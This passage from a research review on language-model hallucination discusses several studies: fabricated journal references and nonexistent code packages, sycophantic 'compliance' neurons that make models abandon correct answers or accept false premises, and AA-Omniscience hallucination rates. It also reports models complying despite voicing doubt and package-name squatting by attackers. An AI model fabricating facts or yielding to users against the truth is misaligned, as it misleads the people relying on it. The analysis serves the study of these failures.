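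| Contrasting layers (DoLa) | Software subtracts an earlier layer's token scores from the last layer's | Down by 1–3%, and by about 8% for the smallest model's stories |
| Retrieval | Software adds relevant documents to the prompt | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear direction |

The methods had little effect on how often the models met the constraints and solved the problems correctly. The study did not measure hallucination, so it cannot show whether the methods that did not reduce originality also prevented errors in these tasks. It does make it unlikely that such methods always reduce originality, since a model that checks its draft can become more original.

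*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the wording of a prompt affects the scientific ideas that models produce. Six models were given 100 open-ended problems in ten fields, with a strict prompt that told them to adhere to facts and a relaxed one that encouraged innovation. With the relaxed prompt, the share of GPT-4o's answers that judges rated as original, valuable and feasible rose from 9.6% to 18.6%, and the share with serious errors and no useful idea fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. The first share rose and the second fell for all six models.

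The definitions may explain part of the fall in errors. An answer counted as defective only if it lacked innovation or practical use, so an answer with the same mistake but a better idea might no longer count. Yang and colleagues call the useful answers "intelligent hallucinations", but a speculative proposal in reply to a request for new ideas is not a confident falsehood in the sense used here. Retrieval reduced both kinds of answer in all six models, so it did reduce originality somewhat in this test.

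### References that must come from journals

In some tasks, accuracy conflicts with an explicit condition. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Many of the best-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences, not in journals. The models had to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, and add no explanation. They could express doubt only through a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each reference.

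The table gives shares of the 250 references in each condition. A distorted reference describes a real conference paper or preprint as a journal article. The last column gives the remaining share, which includes some articles with minor errors. Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off entirely, so "no" for Gemini means the minimal setting.

| Model | Reasoning | Real, but not from a journal | Distorted | Invented | Real journal article |
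|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | no | 74.8% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | yes | 13.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 66.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 26.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 49.2% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly failed to follow the prompt's instruction to list journal articles. They listed real conference papers instead, often with accurate details. With reasoning, they followed the instruction far more often but were less accurate. One reasoning model said that Autoformer, a well-known forecasting paper from the NeurIPS conference, had appeared in an IEEE journal, and gave a false volume number and page numbers. Distortion roughly doubled in both models with reasoning. The rise in invented references was statistically significant only for Gemini.

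A distorted reference is harder to catch than an invented one, because a search for the title finds a real paper. Of the 57 references that the reasoning models invented, 25 were presented as survey articles, which is plausible because surveys exist on almost every topic.

The last column suggests that reasoning mostly helped the models meet the condition with real journal articles, although Niimi presents the result as a trade between compliance and truth. When GPT-5.2 reasoned, the share of real papers that were not journal articles fell by about 62 percentage points. The share of real journal articles rose by about 53 points, and that of distorted and invented references together rose by about 9. For Gemini, the fall was 40 points and the rises were 28 and 12. The condition was difficult but not impossible to meet, and the extra distorted and invented references came when the models ran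 out of suitable articles and still had to return ten.

The effect on accuracy also differed between the models. The share of references that described a real paper, from a journal or not, with fully accurate details rose from 56% to 66% in GPT-5.2 and fell from 63% to 49% in Gemini.

### Code that nobody can write

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that cannot be met, of 24 kinds and in six programming languages. Some ask for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others mention packages, compiler options or protocols that don't exist. The rest include misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong language and altered versions of classic problems.

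The researchers gave these requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The models wrote code that relied on something false in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, such as by correcting a misspelled name. General caution doesn't explain the refusals, because the models refused only 1 of 1,547 similar requests that they could have met.

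About two thirds of the fabrications came with no warning. In another 19%, the code came with a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible. Those hedged answers would not count as hallucinations in the sense used here, but they show that a model can detect a problem and still comply. These percentages are approximate because the language model that classified the behaviour agreed with human labels only 67% of the time. It agreed 94% of the time on whether a response was a fabrication, a refusal or a sound answer.

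Model size helped much more with some requests than with others. The table gives the share of requests on which models fabricated.

| Request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out by theory or contradictory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible things that don't exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Of these, JavaScript and Rust packages | 100% | 90% | 85% |
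| Misspellings, wrong-language libraries and others | 34% | 10% | 13% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, gave fabricated answers to all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. When asked to use a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. These fabrications are dangerous because an attacker can register a package under a name that models tend to accept and wait for developers to install it.

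Textbooks often cover the limits of computation, but no text lists all the packages that nobody has published. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a plausible name is missing from what it learned. The same difficulty arises with invented people and concepts, and it may explain why model size helps less with these requests. The comparison across sizes is confounded because the models with up to 32 billion parameters ran with compressed weights and the larger ones did not. However, OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which share a training recipe, each fabricated on 46% of requests overall.

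MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, was the main exception, fabricating on only 31% of requests for things that don't exist. On 28 of 361 prompts, including 8 that had a solution, it reached its output limit before answering. With a limit eight times as high, it finished 23 of the 28.

### Informative answers and true answers

Most users want detailed answers, but each added detail could be wrong. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on human-written answers full of specialised facts. When the amount of this data increased from a tenth of the set to all of it, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from about 57% to 50%. The drop occurred after only three passes through the data, so stopping training early does not always prevent the damage from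 unfamiliar facts.

The researchers then added LIMA, a small collection of detailed and helpful answers. The model's helpfulness score rose from 15.6 to 26.3, while the share of true claims in biographies fell by another three points. Removing the claims that the base model was unsure about raised truthfulness and lowered helpfulness. Part of this trade-off comes from how helpfulness was scored. The language model that scored it was instructed to ignore whether answers were true, so a detailed but invented biography could score higher than a short, accurate one.

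As an alternative, the researchers kept the full answers and trained the model to list its doubtful claims at the end. Helpfulness and truthfulness did not change significantly, but the lists separated false claims from true ones with only 50% to 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best threshold on the underlying uncertainty measure reached only about 62%.

Older results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, show a similar tension, which also depends on scoring because "No comment" counts as truthful but not informative. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes instructions that achieved very high truthfulness by eliciting such answers, and *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports a trade-off with helpfulness when researchers steered a model more strongly towards truth. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024),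 truthfulness kept rising as the influence of instruction tuning grew, while informativeness peaked early, possibly because the model declined more questions.

Better training can improve both truthfulness and informativeness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports a small gain in answers that were both truthful and informative. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on shared ChatGPT conversations raised the share of truthful answers from 45% to 77% and left the share of informative answers at about 86%. Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter version on the same data raised truthful answers from 36% to 81% but lowered informative ones from 92% to 71%. These results differ too much to fit a fixed trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness.

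### Neurons linked to compliance

Models may invent packages and references for the same reason that they agree with a mistaken user. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is one form of a general tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth. In six models, they found that the activity of fewer than one in a thousand neurons predicted, with 70% to 84% accuracy, whether an answer to a trivia question was wrong.

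When the researchers amplified these neurons, the models generally became more compliant in other ways too. They more often accepted false premises, such as the idea that cats have feathers, and more often abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They also followed misleading documents and harmful instructions more often. Compliance did not rise steadily in every model.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters. The neurons it identified also predicted wrong answers, but suppressing them lowered one model's TriviaQA accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so some of that drop may have come from the model refusing more often. In the same model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so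 a different set might have worked equally well. The study did not test compliance. A link between compliance and hallucination remains plausible, but nobody has shown that it is specific to a particular set of neurons. Similarly, the creativity components may affect accuracy without being where the conflict arises.

### Whether clearer instructions remove the conflict

A competing interpretation is that these experiments reveal badly specified tasks more than conflicting abilities. A prompt that doesn't say what matters most, or that leaves no acceptable way to fail, encourages a model to make something up. Open rubrics are one way to state the task more fully.

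Some evidence suggests that the wording of a prompt affects how often models make errors. The models in the study of scientific ideas made fewer serious errors when the prompt encouraged innovation, and the models in Jung and Gonen's tests made fewer when the question did not presuppose that an invented concept was real. Models also fabricated on 64% of impossible coding requests presented as examples for internal documentation, but on 43% of those presented as coming from someone learning the language. The 95% interval for this 21-point gap runs from 8 to 34 points. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves.

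Niimi's prompt stated the condition clearly, and the reasoning models distorted references because they tried to meet it. The prompt did not say they could return fewer than ten references or leave a field blank. Niimi recommends giving models this permission but did not test it. Repeating the experiment with that permission would show how many distorted and invented references disappear, and how many correct ones are also lost.

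Permission to refuse is unlikely to be enough to stop models from fabricating answers about invented packages. The requests by Dasu and colleagues did not prevent models from refusing, and the same models corrected or rejected most misspelled names. An instruction to stop whenever something seems wrong might prevent many of the 19% of fabrications in which the model voiced a doubt and carried on. It would do less for the two thirds that came with no warning, because a model can follow the instruction only if it suspects that the package is fictional. If the instruction made models more suspicious in general, they might also start refusing real packages, which they currently almost never do.

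Software can check package names against a public registry without requiring self-knowledge from the model. These checks would catch many of the fabrications that install or import something nonexistent. They would miss the 18% of fabrications about nonexistent things in which the code used only real components and would run, but the model falsely described what it did.

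## What differences between deployed models show

The pretraining objective alone does not determine how often a finished assistant hallucinates. Nearly all deployed chatbots start from the same objective, predicting the next token, yet models with about the same knowledge hallucinate at different rates. On one test in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a little over half the questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions and Gemini to about 23%.

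### How AA-Omniscience measures hallucination

Those figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models must answer from memory, without web search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

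A language model sorts each response into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that expresses uncertainty without giving a value as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. To find the share of all questions that it got wrong, multiply by the share it did not get right:

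error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to those instead of abstaining. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly, and most of the answers it gave were correct.

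The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, declined far more of the questions it could not answer than GPT-5.5 did, and its hallucination rate was only 26%. But its accuracy was 16%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, nearly three in five of the answers it gave were false, compared with about two in five of GPT-5.5's.

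Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each error carries a penalty of 1. GPT-5.5's net score is 57 − 37, or 20.

### Similar knowledge, different rates

The table gives results on the first version of the test. The error rates, and the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
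|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring 2026 | 55% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 43% | 94% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 37% | 96% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, updated | July 2026 | 37% | 84% | 53% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by even more. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had shown the same pattern on SimpleQA in 2025.

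Models from different companies differ in many ways, so two versions of one model make a better comparison. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4 Flash without changing its size of 284 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy stayed at 37% while its hallucination rate fell by 11 percentage points to 84%. The updated model therefore abstained or gave a partial answer instead of a wrong one on about 7% of all questions. If DeepSeek had mainly added facts, accuracy should have risen. A change in post-training is a more likely cause, although the test results can't confirm it.

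OpenAI's models changed more sharply. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy rose by four points. If GPT-6 Astra had only abstained more often, it would have lost some correct answers, so it must also have had more knowledge, or been better at identifying which questions it could answer correctly.

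These differences are evidence against any theory in which the pretraining objective fully determines the hallucination rate of a finished assistant. They don't contradict the singleton theorem, because a finished assistant need not be calibrated.

The view that models have no built-in way to decline fits DeepSeek's April models best. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested V4 Pro and V4 Flash, they behaved almost like a classifier without an "unknown" option, even though the prompt invited them to abstain. Grok 4.20 also has to choose one token after another, but its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard that spring was only 17%, which suggests that training can make up for much of what the softmax lacks.

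The view that scoring rewards guessing fits the spread in hallucination rates better, because rewards for abstaining can differ between models that know the same amount. But a developer might also get a lower rate by adding refusals to the fine-tuning examples, or by removing examples whose facts the model never learned. The comparisons show that something besides the basic pretraining objective matters a great deal, but developers disclose too little about their training data and rewards for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

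### The newest models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test. According to its methodology page, it removed the questions that were easiest for current models, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The range from DeepSeek V4 Pro's 94% in April to about 4% for a Gemini 4 model in November therefore mixes results from two tests. The new questions may not have changed the rates much, since GPT-6 Astra had 51% on the old version and 50% on the new one, but that is only one model.

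The next table covers version 1.1 of the test. It combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its current page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some values are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score, so rounding makes them approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
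| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum reasoning) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum reasoning) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high reasoning) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four models, but it also has the most right answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude Opus 5.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 has so few of these questions that its wrong answers, which are 12% of all its responses, make up more than half of them.

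More knowledge can even raise the hallucination rate. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned to answer correctly one more question in every hundred, all from those it now declines, and changed in no other way. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its error rate would stay at 12%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The questions a stronger model misses also tend to be harder than those a weaker model misses, so the two models' hallucination rates describe behaviour on different questions.

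This makes OpenAI's latest results hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2. If a model's accuracy rose from 60% to 66% while its hallucination rate rose from 50% to 59%, it would still answer about 20% of all questions incorrectly. Without the accuracy figures for both models, the higher rate doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra gives more false answers than GPT-6 Astra.

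A model's hallucination rate can also depend on its reasoning setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a figure far below the 11% in the table, but the two are compatible because Carbon's rate is 4% at its medium setting and 11% at its high one. For Fable 5.2, the published scores imply a rate close to 58% at each of its three highest settings. A hallucination rate therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, which headlines usually omit.

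### How much of a low rate comes from refusing

A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows much, because a program that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a program's net score, also zero, would have put it fourth among the 36 models in their first results. Very small models can have rates close to zero. MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1% in a mid-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, meaning it declined or only partly answered almost everything it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%.

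Gemini 4 Argon answers nearly half the questions correctly, so it is not in that position, but it leaves the other half without a full answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. Based on the figures in the table, Fable 5.2 has the highest average score of the four models as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about three times the credit for a right one. When the penalty is just over three times the credit, both Gemini models score higher. A student collecting ideas would be better off with Fable 5.2, while a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer Argon, which would often fail to answer but would seldom mislead.

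The Gemini results are also relevant to whether models can identify questions they would get wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias found no leading model that combined high accuracy with few errors on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Carbon came closer to that combination on a harder set of questions, answering 58% correctly and 5% incorrectly.

Nobody has published how many of the questions that Carbon declined it could have answered. If it would have got a quarter of them right by guessing, the bell-curve formula that relates AUROC to withheld answers gives an AUROC of about 0.94. If it would have got half right, the formula gives about 0.86. Both values are above the range of 0.70 to 0.85 in the published studies, which mostly cover older models, so the discrimination gap may be narrowing.

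This estimate is rough because it treats partial answers as abstentions. The test also covers 42 topics, which could make the task easier, since a model might decline whole areas in which it is weak without recognising gaps in the areas it knows well. Those gaps cause the errors that are hardest to detect. Making Carbon answer every question, then comparing its answers with its original abstentions topic by topic, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

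### The trend over time

The hallucination rates of OpenAI's models on the first version of the test rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. However, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 49% for GPT-5 to 37% for GPT-5.5. This happened because GPT-5.5 lacked the answer much less often, even though it guessed slightly more often when it didn't know.

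Models have improved more consistently in knowledge than in abstaining when they don't know the answer. The best net score in the first results was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. By the following spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 55% and hallucination rate of 50% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard implied a net score above 30. Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on what should be harder questions. Much of this fits the statistical view and the work on recall. As models store and retrieve more of what their training text contains, they have to guess or abstain on fewer questions. The statistical view also predicts that some such questions will remain, and Fable 5.2 still fails to answer about a fifth of the benchmark's questions correctly.

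Scoring has changed over the same period. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues found that popular leaderboards gave almost no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis now ranks models by an index of nine tests in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. It also runs a test of legal work, built with the company Harvey, in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

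If leaderboards influence developers, hallucination rates should fall after such changes. OpenAI's rate fell with GPT-6 Astra, ten months after AA-Omniscience appeared, but rose again with GPT-6.2. DeepSeek released models with rates of 94% and 96% five months after the benchmark appeared. The timing is compatible with some influence from leaderboards but doesn't demonstrate it. A weight of 5% may also be too small to matter much to a developer who can gain more from better coding.

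Because of how the index combines the two measures, a model can score lower after answering more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred that it now declines, its index score would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. An index that used the error rate or the net score would avoid this.

Models have improved on tests, but the number of known failures in court has risen. Voss cites a public tracker that had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations faced sanctions of more than $110,000. The rise is not evidence that models had become worse, because more lawyers may have been using them, some with older models, and courts had learned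 to check. It does show that the number of false answers in use can grow greatly even when a smaller share of answers is false.

### Long conversations and web search

AA-Omniscience consists of short, separate questions. *HalluHard* (2026) is closer to ordinary professional use, with 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Each conversation has several turns, so a false statement in an early reply becomes part of the input for later ones. An automated judge checks the answers by searching the web, following the references the model cites, and reading the sources in full, including PDFs.

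On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search hallucinated in around 30%. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The percentages can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, because HalluHard checks the content of open-ended answers.

Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, as the statistical view predicts, since a search can supply a fact that appeared once in the training text or not at all. But if missing facts were the only cause, a good search tool should have removed more than half of the hallucinations. Some of the rest may have occurred because the search found nothing useful, and others because the model misread a source or went beyond what it supported, but the overall rates do not separate these causes.

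Conflicting demands on a model may explain part of the remainder. Someone who asks for legal research wants a detailed answer with a reference for every point, and a model can appear to satisfy that request by citing a real source for a claim the source doesn't support. Similarly, models given impossible coding requests produced code when they should have objected. Hallucination rates in HalluHard varied with the subject, the position in the conversation and the amount of reasoning, as well as with the model, so the task itself also has an effect. To find out how much of the task's effect comes from conflicting demands, researchers would have to repeat the conversations and give the models explicit permission to leave claims out.

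A model with search tools still needs knowledge of its own. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has to understand the context and the acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. It also has to recognise that it needs to search. A model that is confident of a wrong expansion of "PGGB" may never look it up. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may work well with search tools, because the software can respond to an abstention by looking for an answer elsewhere.

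### Answers that are out of date or too general

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found errors that neither benchmark is designed to isolate. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then examined the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

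Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. This may be because well-known false claims attract many published corrections, which would make the truth about them easy to learn. The chatbots did worse when a policy or a figure had changed, and sometimes presented the old version as current. They also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers.

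Outdated answers fit the open-world argument better than the singleton theorem. A rule that changed last month may have appeared thousands of times in its old form in the training data, so the model may have no internal sign of doubt. A penalty for guessing would do little if the model is confident, but checking a current official page would often correct the answer.

The four-nations errors have less to do with abstention. A chatbot that gives the English rule to a user in Scotland may be able to state both rules, and refusing to answer wouldn't help the user. It should ask where the user lives or set out the differences. AA-Omniscience can't detect this failure, because its questions contain all the context needed for a single correct answer. Full Fact's sample is too small and too focused on the UK to rank models or to estimate how often they hallucinate in general.
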